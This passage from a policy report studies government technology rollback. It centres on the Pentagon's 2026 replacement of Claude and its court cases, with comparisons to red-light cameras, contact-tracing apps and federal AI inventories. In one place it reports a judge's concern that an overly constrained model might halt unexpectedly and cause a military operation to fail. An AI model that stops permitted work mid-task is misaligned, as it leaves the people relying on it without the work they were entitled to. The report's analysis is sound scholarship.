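Hegseth then announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government normally uses this label for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth also declared in a post that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*).

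The formal decision was narrower than the post. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by 2 September.

Anthropic argued that Hegseth had no authority over contractors' other dealings with the company, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Microsoft apparently took a similar view, since it would keep offering Claude to customers other than the Defense Department, according to The Jerusalem Post. Some military contractors cut their ties with Anthropic anyway.

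### Where the military used Claude

In November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, which makes data analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies. Claude reached classified networks through this partnership. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it was the first of the most advanced AI models to run there. Trump ordered Claude's removal only 15 months after the partnership was announced.

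In that time Claude had become part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing intelligence and selecting targets. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven drew on large amounts of classified data during the Iran campaign to propose targets and rank them by priority. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026) reported that the military had also used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Staff also used Claude for more routine work, such as searching large datasets, and many wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

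The Pentagon used Claude in a war for months after officially calling it a risk to national security. One expert told Reuters that this was "the clearest signal" of how much the Pentagon valued Claude. The continued use suggests that officials did not think the risk was immediate. It does not prove that their stated concern was insincere, because switching off a tool in the middle of a campaign can be more dangerous than phasing it out.

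### What the replacement required

Replacing Claude was easier than rebuilding what people had attached to it. "It's simple to swap out the models," a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But developers refine a prompt, the written instruction given to a model, by trial and error until that model responds reliably. Another model may interpret the same words or format its answer differently. This matters most in a workflow, a series of automated tasks that each use the result of the previous one, because a small difference early on can cause errors in every later step.

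Maven had many prompts and workflows, some of which developers had built with Claude Code. Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software, according to a Reuters report that Air Force Times carried in March. Developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose the AI agents they had created to sort through data.

The replacements also needed security approval. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Few substitutes were ready. In late February xAI had only just agreed to let the Pentagon use its model, Grok, on classified networks, and Google and OpenAI were still negotiating over classified work.

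In mid-March, the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take over a month even to start moving operations in Iran to other products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on its classified systems in early June.

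Users also had to learn what a different model did well and where it made mistakes. One contractor said the department's career IT staff hated the change because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

The way the military used Claude probably made the change easier. Claude can carry out long tasks on its own, but Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the department used it more like a chatbot. A person who reads each answer can notice when a new model performs worse. Replacing a model that acted without review would take much more testing beforehand.

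### Resistance inside the department

Reuters found in March that many staff and contractors did not want to give up Claude and that some were delaying. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to move slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the six months ran out.

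Contractors had to report how much they relied on Anthropic and begin phasing out its products. They could rebuild quickly around a competitor, or remove Claude so that they could restore it if the department reversed its decision. Preparing for a return was sensible for a business, but it gave contractors a reason not to commit fully to the replacement.

One official considered the change wasteful but said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Employees were already doing some of Claude's former work by hand in Excel.

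Most of these people spoke anonymously, and they had reason to emphasise the difficulties because they liked the tool or would have to do the extra work. Still, the resistance fits Collingridge's account of entrenchment. After little more than a year with Claude on classified networks, people had built their work around it and wanted to keep it.

Defense Department staff could delay the removal but not prevent it. They answered directly to the people who had given the order, which named one product, set a date and had the president's public support. Officials could also require contractors to list where they used Claude. In New Orleans, by contrast, police had been able to use face recognition without the city council's knowledge because the council relied on them to report it.

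### When the department stopped using Claude

On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael said that all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October an official said that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

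Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish article based on the BBC's reporting, says the BBC's sources gave a different account of Maven. The sources, most of them anonymous, were former defence officials and contractors who had worked on the Pentagon's AI projects. They said Claude was still in Maven in late September, and that the military had used it until then for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in operations against Iran.

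Michael was better placed to know the state of the whole department, but he had publicly called Amodei "a liar" and wanted the replacement to look like a success. Former officials may have relied on old information or on what colleagues told them, while contractors working on the systems could have seen parts that senior officials overlooked. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir had moved Maven's main functions while some users' workflows still depended on Claude. Outsiders can't check either account because the systems are classified.

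The disagreement affects what the case shows about entrenchment. If Michael was right, the department replaced Claude in Maven, one of its most important systems, well before the deadline. If the BBC's sources were right, Maven was among the last systems to change, as one would expect, because it had the most work built around the model.

By either account, the replacement took about 220 days from Trump's order. It finished roughly a month after the department's deadline, and Genbeta notes that nobody has explained the delay. But it was much quicker than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had said certification could take. Officials may have shortened the approval process or used approvals already under way. If they cut back on testing to move faster, errors may appear later.

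Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, ended the automatic fraud findings made by its MiDAS software but was still using the software years later. The Pentagon had far more money and a more urgent order. A language model is probably also easier to replace than a benefits database, because competing models accept ordinary written instructions and can do many of the same jobs.

People disagree about whether the new models were better. Michael said that people using Maven liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. In March, one contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These are individual impressions, formed months apart while the models were changing quickly.

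One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified AI tools, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of Claude against its replacements.

### Conflicting court rulings

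Anthropic sued the government on 9 March. The department had designated the company under two different laws, so the challenges went to two courts.

Vincent reports that a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer and found the Pentagon's actions troubling and retaliatory. The ruling did not stop the removal. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review it. Michael said on 10 September that Anthropic was "still a supply chain risk" because that court had not suspended the designation while it considered the case.

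On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's presence in its systems created a security risk covered by the act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a model with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the department had punished it for its views on AI safety.

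Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required.

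A week later 17 former national security officials, including former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, filed a brief supporting a rehearing. They argued that the security reason was a pretext, because the department had announced the penalty on social media before it began any formal process. Hegseth's post did come four days before the formal determination, but that alone does not show that the reason was false, because officials can reach a justified decision first and do the paperwork afterwards. The former officials also warned that any contractor could receive the same treatment if it fell out of favour with the government.

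The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are few, but they show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings.

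A victory for Anthropic could remove the label, but it would presumably not require the department to buy Claude again. Anthropic would have to compete with models that contractors have now built into their systems. The department could still return to Claude under this administration or another, particularly if a future version is clearly better for some military task.

### A change of supplier while military AI grew

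The Pentagon's use of AI appears to have expanded while it was removing Claude. By the end of August, the Pentagon had added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil. One official told Vincent that staff had been ordered to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. In September, the defence news site Defense One ran an article headlined "Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app". None of this measures total use.

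Michael said the department would have been wrong to depend on a single model even without its dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. The department now plans to use several. Collingridge also advised keeping several technical options open, and the policy should make it easier to drop any one company's model. But it could also make language models as a whole harder to give up, because staff have less reason to practise working without them if another model is always available when one fails.

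If officials discovered a flaw common to all the leading models, such as a reliable way for an enemy to mislead them with planted documents, changing suppliers would not help. The department would need enough analysts and planners to work without the models, at least until someone fixed the flaw. The employees who went back to Excel in March could still do some of Claude's tasks themselves, though less efficiently. But the department never had to find out whether it could run a campaign like the one in Iran without any language model.

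The department also withdrew Claude for a different reason than those wait-and-see policy is meant to handle. It wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use AI, and it expected competitors to provide the same capability. The model had not harmed people or performed badly. The case shows that a large agency can replace a model within months when its leaders insist, but not that they would accept losing a useful capability to prevent harm.

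The day before Trump's order, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the military project from which Maven developed, wrote that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", and least of all for fully autonomous weapons. His concern applied to every supplier, but the department responded to its dispute with Anthropic by installing more large language models.

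## How often rollback happens: counts that include the systems that stayed

Measuring how often governments withdraw the technologies they adopt requires counts that include the systems still in use. Such counts exist for American red-light cameras, COVID-19 contact-tracing apps and AI in US federal agencies. They show that withdrawal is fairly common, but they seldom record whether harm was the reason. The Pentagon stopped using Claude in a little over seven months, and one list contains 61 paused or cancelled algorithms, but neither gives a rate because neither covers the systems that stayed in use.

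### Calculating a rollback rate

The rollback rate for a year is the number of systems that governments withdrew during the year, divided by the number in use when it began. Suppose 200 cities use the same parking software on 1 January. During the year, six drop it after public arguments, four let their contracts lapse without telling anyone, and 190 keep it. The rate is 10 in 200, or 5%. Someone who collects news reports will find only the six cities that dropped the software publicly, and learn nothing about the other 194. If they also know that 200 cities were using it, they will calculate a rate of 3%, because the four lapsed contracts weren't reported.

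Growth can distort the rate too. If another 60 cities buy the software that year, it has 250 users by December. Dividing the ten withdrawals by 250 gives only 4%, because the total includes cities that have had little time to withdraw. Researchers can avoid this by dividing by the total time the systems spent in service, so a city that joined in July counts as half a year.

Small annual rates also add up. If 5% of the remaining users leave each year, 40% of the original group will have left after ten years. The share of users that have left is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers.

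### Red-light cameras

A red-light camera photographs vehicles that enter a junction after the signal has turned red. Police or trained staff check the photo before anyone receives a fine. New York City started the first American programme in 1992. Since then, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has tracked which communities start and stop using the cameras.

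The number of communities with red light cameras peaked at 533 in 2012 and fell to 467 in 2015, according to IIHS's *Turning off red light cameras costs lives, new research shows* (2016). The CDC, a US federal health agency, gives 338 for January 2022. Hu's *Red light running* counts 351 communities that ran programmes during 2025. The total has dropped by about a third since the peak but has hardly changed since 2022.

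These totals understate how many communities gave up their cameras, because new programmes replaced some of the old ones. At most 351 of the 533 programmes from 2012 were still running in 2025, so at least 182 (34%) had ended. That is equivalent to losing just over 3% of the remaining programmes each year for 13 years.

IIHS's figures for large cities give a more reliable rate because they follow the same cities from the start. Of 79 cities with at least 200,000 people that introduced cameras from 1992 onwards, 22 (28%) had ended their programmes by 2014. The nationwide figures are less complete because IIHS relies largely on news reports, and its *U.S. speed camera communities* (2026) warns that towns and suppliers occasionally start or finish a contract "without media fanfare".

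Switching the cameras off appears to have led to more deaths. *Effects of turning on and off red light cameras on fatal crashes* (Hu and Cicchino, 2017) compared 14 large cities that ended their programmes between 2010 and 2014 with 29 cities in the same regions that kept theirs. The expected crash rates were based on the trend in the cities that kept their cameras, adjusted for population density and for unemployment, which affects how much people drive. In the cities that switched off, the rate of fatal crashes caused by red-light running was 30% higher than expected, and the rate of all fatal crashes at junctions with signals was 16% higher. IIHS estimates from the 16% figure that keeping the cameras would have prevented 63 deaths.

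The evidence for these increases is weaker than it first appears. Nineteen large cities had switched off their cameras, but Hu and Cicchino left five out of their main analysis because the recession that followed might have distorted the results. When they included all 19, the increases shrank to 18% and 8%, and neither was statistically significant. The cities also chose whether to keep their cameras, so those that gave them up may have differed from those that kept them in ways the researchers could not measure.

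Opponents rightly argue that cameras cause rear-end crashes, because drivers brake hard to avoid a fine. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) describes a review of 35 studies, which found that cameras increased rear-end crashes by 21% but reduced crashes with injuries by about a fifth, since being hit from the side is usually much worse. In *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks* (2020), the economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher studied Houston, where voters had rejected the cameras, and found no evidence that the programme had reduced total accidents or injuries. Another Houston study, which Hu cites, found 23% more right-angle crashes from red-light running at the affected junctions after the city switched its cameras off. On balance the cameras probably prevent serious injuries, and many of the cities that removed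 them probably made their roads more dangerous.

Hu lists the usual reasons cities removed their cameras as falling numbers of fines, trouble paying for the programme and public opposition. Few cities removed them because they had found them harmful. When cameras get more drivers to stop, they issue fewer tickets, so a programme funded by fines can run out of money because it works. Some of the withdrawals may therefore be mistakes, which makes a high rollback rate poor evidence that governments correct bad decisions.

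### Contact-tracing apps

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments released phone apps that warned people who had been near someone infected. Most used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to detect nearby phones. In *Effectiveness, Policy, and User Acceptance of COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Apps* (2022), Liu, Zhou and colleagues searched for national apps in 197 countries up to March 2022 and found them in 95. Seven of those 95 countries (7%) had already discontinued theirs, which the researchers thought was too early.

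Within another year, Europe had largely stopped using the apps. According to the European Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps*, 22 public health authorities launched an app. At the peak in autumn 2021, 19 countries had connected theirs to a shared gateway that let one country's app warn users of another's, and people had downloaded these apps about 206 million times. Countries began to disconnect at the end of 2021, and all 19 had left by February 2023. The Commission attributes the departures to governments ending their apps or to temporary laws expiring, though leaving the gateway does not prove that a country had shut down its app.

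American states ran their own versions, and at one point 28 states used the system (Powers, 2023, *Successful COVID-19 exposure notification system shuts down in most states*). Some stopped as restrictions eased, and most of the rest shut down on 11 May 2023, when Apple, Google and the laboratory association that hosted the servers ended their support. Nobody appears to have repeated the worldwide count since 2022, so the final share of countries that shut down their apps is unknown, but it must be far higher than 7%.

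Governments could give up the apps so completely because they had planned to. The European apps and their gateway were temporary by design, and several countries had passed temporary laws to authorise them. Finland's developers had built a closing screen that thanked users, according to *Implementing and Maintaining a SARS-CoV-2 Exposure Notification Application for Mobile Phones*. By the time Finland ended its app in June 2022, use had dwindled, partly because people were vaccinated or tested themselves at home. Health services could still trace contacts by telephone, as they had before the pandemic.

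A few governments did withdraw an app because of a fault. *Innovative Methods Used in Monitoring COVID-19 in Europe* reports that Slovakia's health information centre pulled its app within months in 2020 over privacy and security problems. Norway stopped its first app that June after the data protection authority objected to its location tracking, then released a less intrusive one in December. Norway's case counts here as a removal followed by a return.

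Shutting down an app also left much of the system behind it in place. *Lessons from the App Store* (Mevsimler, 2023), a study of 34 countries for the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that most still had the infrastructure and could easily reuse it. India had made its app, Aarogya Setu, part of a new health data system. All 34 countries still had the technology and laws behind digital vaccine passports, which people had shown to enter venues or cross borders. The European Commission has kept a procedure for restarting its gateway, which seems sensible for a public health tool but makes the withdrawal easy to reverse.

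### AI in US federal agencies

US federal civilian agencies must publish an inventory of how they use AI. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so the Pentagon's replacement of Claude does not appear. But it includes uses that agencies have retired, which makes it more helpful than the Dutch and British registers.

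FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had marked roughly 9% of the 3,611 entries, or about 325, as retired. That figure is too low as a retirement rate because many of the entries were new to the list. The 2024 inventory is a better base. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts it at about 2,133 entries, so agencies had retired about 15% within a year. GovExec gives a lower total for 2024, 1,757, which would raise the share to about 18%.

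Neither figure is a rollback rate, because a retired entry may describe software that never entered service. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) counts an entry from its 2024 inventory as retired if its "development and/or use has since been discontinued", according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). VA retired 72 uses, almost a third of the 227 it had listed the year before. Some were probably working tools and others abandoned plans, but the inventory does not give a reason for each retirement. MeriTalk reports that of the 295 uses VA kept on its list, 138 were in service, 21 were pilots and 136 were still in development or being bought. Across the government, nearly 60% of uses with a known stage were pilots or at an earlier stage, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*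 (2026).

Other uses may have ended without being labeled as ended. Brookings could match just over 1,000 entries between the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name, only about half of the 2024 total. Agencies may have renamed the rest, merged them, moved them to a separate list of common commercial products, or dropped them. Permanent identification numbers would settle this, but some agencies do not keep them.

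Changes in reporting also affect the totals. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year. The agency told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much, because most of the increase came from listing research projects it had previously left out. If NASA reports fewer of those projects next year, the government could seem to have abandoned hundreds of AI systems.

### The April 2026 deadline

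In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to "cease the use of" any "high-impact" AI whose risks they could not properly reduce. AI is high-impact if it serves as the main basis for decisions or actions with serious effects on people, such as those on benefits or medical care. The rule also required agencies to test these systems, assess and monitor their effects, train staff and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply.

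The 2025 inventory lists 445 high-impact uses, and Brookings found that more than 85% of those in service lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The safeguards themselves may have been in place, but the public had no other way to check.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies did. VA, which had more high-impact uses than any other agency, filled in the missing details for 90 systems in service. It took four systems out of service by retiring them or returning them to an earlier stage. If those four are not among the 90, VA withdrew about 4% of its high-impact systems. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet requirements, and NASA said it had removed such uses, but neither gave a number. The State Department said it had shut nothing down, although its new inventory lists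 a high-impact pilot as retired.

Some agencies met the deadline by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Energy Department did it for two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. These decisions may have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone, but the definition leaves agencies a lot of discretion. Brookings found 32 uses that had counted as risky under the previous administration's rules and no longer did in 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of them, the agency reasoned that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that this can be hard to determine when software informs a human official.

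The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security had posted no update when FedScoop checked. Homeland Security was still using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph a person and search for the face in a government database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, though agencies had received a year's notice of the deadline.

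The rule was mainly meant to make agencies add safeguards, so it could succeed without ending many systems. VA's new entries suggest that it had some effect. Air Force Times quotes a VA official as saying that any high-impact use the department cannot bring into compliance "is discontinued". But few withdrawals are known, and several agencies missed the deadline without any visible penalty. Agencies also decided for themselves which systems the rule covered and whether they had complied.

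### Harm and routine replacement

Governments constantly replace technology for ordinary reasons. Software gets old, a contract ends, a better product appears or the person who championed a pilot leaves. An agency replacing an old system usually wants the change, but an agency responding to harm may have to give up a system it would rather keep.

The federal inventories do not distinguish between dropping a technology and dropping a supplier. GovExec found that agencies named Claude in 25 entries in the 2025 inventories, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. Trump's order requires those agencies to stop using it. If they mark the entries as retired next year, the rollback rate will rise because of a dispute with a supplier. If they keep the entries and switch to another company's model, the inventories will show no withdrawal.

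The studies of abandoned algorithms give reasons for each case but not the total number of systems, and a rate of harm-driven rollback requires both. An inventory could provide that rate by recording whether each retired system had been in service, why the agency stopped using it and what replaced it. Until then, the overall rate of known withdrawals is an upper limit on the rate that harm could explain. For federal AI that limit is about 15% for the year, and the true figure is probably much lower because it would exclude unfinished projects and routine replacements.

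### How long agencies and programmes survive

Political scientists' estimates of how often parts of government end depend heavily on what they count. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman listed 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them (85%) still existed in 1973, a loss of about 0.3% a year. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62% of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended.

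Much of the difference comes from which agencies each researcher followed. Kaufman started with agencies that already existed in 1923, many of which had survived their riskiest early years. He then compared two lists 50 years apart, so an agency founded in 1930 and abolished in 1945 appeared on neither. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his count included those abolished early.

Suppose a government founds 100 agencies, closes half of them within ten years and keeps the rest indefinitely. A researcher who tracks all 100 from the start will find that half of them close, while one who starts in year ten and tracks only the survivors will conclude that agencies never close.

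Kaufman and Lewis also defined the end of an agency differently. Kaufman allowed an agency to change its name and duties and still count as the same organisation. Lewis treated an agency as ended if a reorganisation changed it enough, even if another body took over some of its work. Many of the endings in Lewis's study are therefore more like changing a technology's supplier than removing the technology. Kaufman also covered mainly agencies inside the established departments, while Lewis included many outside them.

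Berry, Burden and Howell's *After Enactment* (2010) tracked the federal domestic spending programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003 and found that they were far from permanent. A programme was more likely to end when the balance of parties in Congress had shifted since the programme began. Lewis similarly found that agencies were more likely to be ended under presidents opposed to them. A change of government can also end the use of a technology, as it did with Britain's identity cards, and that change may come years after anyone first notices a harm.

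Agencies are a poor proxy for technologies because one agency can use several generations of computers. But the studies suggest that a system's chance of withdrawal depends on its age. Most federal AI is new, so its retirements may resemble the early agency closures that Lewis counted, and its high retirement rate may fall as the surviving systems age.

A falling rollback rate would fit Collingridge's account of entrenchment but would not prove it. If agencies drop their worst tools early, the ones that remain will be better on average, and the rate will fall even if none has become harder to remove. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how useful each system was, which the inventories do not reliably record.

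### The rates side by side

The shares in the table cover different periods and count different things, so an average would be meaningless. The figure for all red-light cameras is a minimum. The federal AI figures include projects that never entered service, and the European figure counts countries that disconnected from the gateway. A dash means no reliable total exists.

| Technology | Number adopted | Number withdrawn | Period | Share withdrawn |
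|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-light cameras, large US cities | 79 | 22 | 1992–2014 | 28% |
| Red-light cameras, all US communities | 533 in use in 2012 | At least 182 | 2012–2025 | At least 34% |
| Flock licence plate cameras, US communities | Over 5,000 | 268 | January 2025–October 2026 | About 5% |
| Contact-tracing apps, countries worldwide | 95 | 7 | 2020–March 2022 | 7% |
| Contact-tracing apps, countries on the European gateway | 19 | 19 | 2020–February 2023 | 100% |
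| AI uses, US civilian agencies | 2,133 listed in 2024 | About 325 | 2024–2025 | About 15% |
| AI uses, VA only | 227 listed in 2024 | 72 | 2024–2025 | 32% |
| Automated decision systems, several countries | – | About 31 | Up to 2020 | – |
| Police face recognition, United States | – | – | 2019–2026 | – |

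## What separates the rollbacks that lasted from those that did not

In six of the 18 withdrawals compared below, the technology later came back, and in all six it belonged to police or an army that still wanted it. Governments could stop using a technology more easily if they had a working fallback or had used it little, but neither reliably prevented its return.

### The cases compared

The table's second column gives the time from the first documented warning to the end of use. Where the date of the first warning is unclear, it gives the time in service as an upper limit, marked "up to". The last eight rows are the six returns and two withdrawals that are too recent to judge.

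| Case | Warning to withdrawal | Trigger | Fallback | Who gained from continued use | Kind | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity cards, UK | Up to 5 years | Change of government | Passports, driving licences | Hardly anyone yet | Removal | None; a new scheme died in 2026 |
| Phone records, NSA | Over 5 years from the leak | The agency's own doubts | Targeted orders | Analysts, slightly | Removal | None known |
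| Voting machines, Netherlands | 1 year | Campaigners' security test | Paper ballots | Local officials | Removal | None |
| Voting machines, Germany | Under 4 years | Court ruling | Paper ballots | Local officials | Removal | None |
| Paperless voting, US states | Over 20 years | Disputed results, cyberattacks, ageing machines | Paper ballots | Election officials | Removal, nearly complete | None known |
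| Robodebt, Australia | 5 years | Government legal advice | Checks by staff | The federal budget | Removal | None known |
| MiDAS fraud findings, Michigan | Up to 2 years | Lawsuit, federal pressure | Trained staff | The benefits agency | Removal of one function | None; the software stayed |
| RUGs care formula, Arkansas | Up to 3 years | Court ruling | None ready | The state budget | Probably removal | None known |
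| SyRI, Netherlands | Up to 6 years | Court ruling | Ordinary fraud checks | Benefit agencies | Removal | Unclear |
| Chemical weapons, US | 66 years from the 1925 ban on use, then 32 to destroy them | Easing of the Cold War | Conventional and nuclear arms | The army, less and less | Removal | None |
| Face recognition, New Orleans | About a month | Police admission of use | Detective work | Detectives | Removal | 2022 |
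| Face recognition, Virginia | Unknown | State law | Detective work | Local police | Removal | 2022 |
| Live face recognition, South Wales | Up to 3 years | Court ruling | Ordinary policing | Police | Removal | 2023 |
| Streetlight cameras, San Diego | Up to 2 years | Residents' protests | Ordinary policing | Police | Removal | 2023 |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | Up to 11 years | Critical review, protests | Ordinary patrols | Police, the supplier | Removal | Similar programme by 2021 |
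| Landmines, Finland | About 15 years | Treaty | Anti-tank mines, drones | The army | Removal | Left the treaty in 2026 |
| Plate readers, San Diego | Up to 3 years | Lawsuit, police misuse | Ordinary policing | Police | Removal | Too early to tell |
| Claude, Pentagon | 7 months from the order | Presidential order | Other AI models | Military staff | Supplier change | Too early to tell |

### Weak performance

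Governments do not always find it easy to give up a tool that works badly. The NSA shut down its phone records programme after it had produced almost nothing the FBI did not already know. But the Australian government ran Robodebt for more than four years, even though officials knew before the launch that averaging produced wrong debts.

The NSA programme and Robodebt differed in who bore the consequences of their mistakes. The NSA had to fund the equipment, correct the data and answer to a court. Robodebt's errors cost welfare recipients money, and the government counted the money it collected from them as savings. Bad performance seems to end a system when it disappoints the people who run it, but not necessarily when it harms only other people.

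Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains why officials may be slow to correct such errors. A firm with a poor product loses customers to its competitors, but a benefit claimant can't switch to a rival welfare agency. Governments also have no measure of a policy's success as simple as a price, and the policy's effects may take years to appear. A politician who ends a bad programme faces the difficulties immediately, while a successor may enjoy the benefit. Pierson quotes David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem".

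If this argument is right, there should be a long gap between warning and withdrawal. That fits Robodebt, where the gap was five years, and paperless voting in the United States, where it was two decades, but not the Dutch case, where it was one year.

### A usable fallback

The Dutch could act that quickly because they had paper ballots to fall back on, while Arkansas had no substitute for its care formula. Johnson and colleagues recommend that agencies plan and budget for a backup before they need it.

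All six technologies that returned had some kind of fallback, so having one does not ensure that a withdrawal lasts. Finland is the clearest example, since its army went back to landmines despite having replacements it valued.

How well a fallback replaces the technology may matter more than whether one exists. Dutch volunteers with paper ballots could do everything the machines had done, but more slowly. A detective without face recognition can still investigate, but may have no other way to identify a stranger in a photograph, so police have a reason to ask for the tool again each time a case stalls.

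### Shallow integration

Britain scrapped its identity cards before anyone's work depended on them. New Orleans police had also integrated face recognition very lightly. They relied on other agencies' software, so the tool was easy to stop using but just as easy to take up again.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models how integration grows. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Some buyers naturally prefer A and others prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each chooses once. Under increasing returns, each purchase makes a technology more valuable to the next buyer, perhaps because its makers improve it or because users can share something.

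Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, A and B, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds *r* to its value for later buyers. A buyer who leans towards A gets *a* + *rn*<sub>A</sub> from choosing A and *b* + *rn*<sub>B</sub> from choosing B, where *a* is larger than *b* and *n* is the number of earlier buyers of each technology. This buyer will still choose B once B's lead, *n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub>, exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. If *a* is 10, *b* is 8 and *r* is 0.1, B needs a lead of more than 20 buyers. After that, everyone picks B and its lead can only grow, even if A would have been better for most people in the long run.

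The cost of intervening depends on timing. When B leads by 25 buyers, any subsidy above 0.5 will bring this buyer back to A. When B leads by 1,000, the subsidy has to exceed 98. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version, adds that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make this lock-in worse.

The model helps explain why the Dutch could give up voting machines even though almost every municipality had them. A town gained little from its neighbours having them too, so *r* was close to zero. In Flock's shared network of plate readers, *r* is larger, and Richmond's departure suggests that increasing returns can speed up an exit as well as prevent one.

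In Arthur's model, however, buyers keep the technology they choose, so the model is better at explaining why new buyers don't pick an alternative than why a government stops using a technology it has adopted. Not every technology has increasing returns, either. Hydropower, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because engineers use the best dam sites first.

Pierson applies the same reasoning to organisations and lists four sources of increasing returns, taken from Arthur's work: high set-up costs, skills people learn through use, benefits from coordinating with others, and expectations about which option will win. Several of these applied to Pentagon staff, who had built their work around Claude but still lost it within eight months. Pierson allows that a government can sometimes force everyone to change course together, particularly when switching is easy. Competing AI models made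 switching fairly easy here.

### Court rulings and expiring contracts

Germany has voted on paper since its constitutional court ruled against voting machines in 2009. The judges objected to a basic feature of the machines, that citizens could not check the count. South Wales Police also lost in court, over live face recognition, but resumed using it within three years. In that case the judges objected to missing safeguards, which the police could add.

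This contrast supports the argument in *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem* (Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser, 2014) that governments deliberately end a technology only when officials come to see the problem differently, because otherwise calls for action lead nowhere. The German court changed the question from whether the machines had miscounted to whether voters could verify the count. After the British ruling, the police could still see face recognition as a sound tool with inadequate rules. The theory is hard to test, because a changed view of a problem is easiest to identify once the technology has gone.

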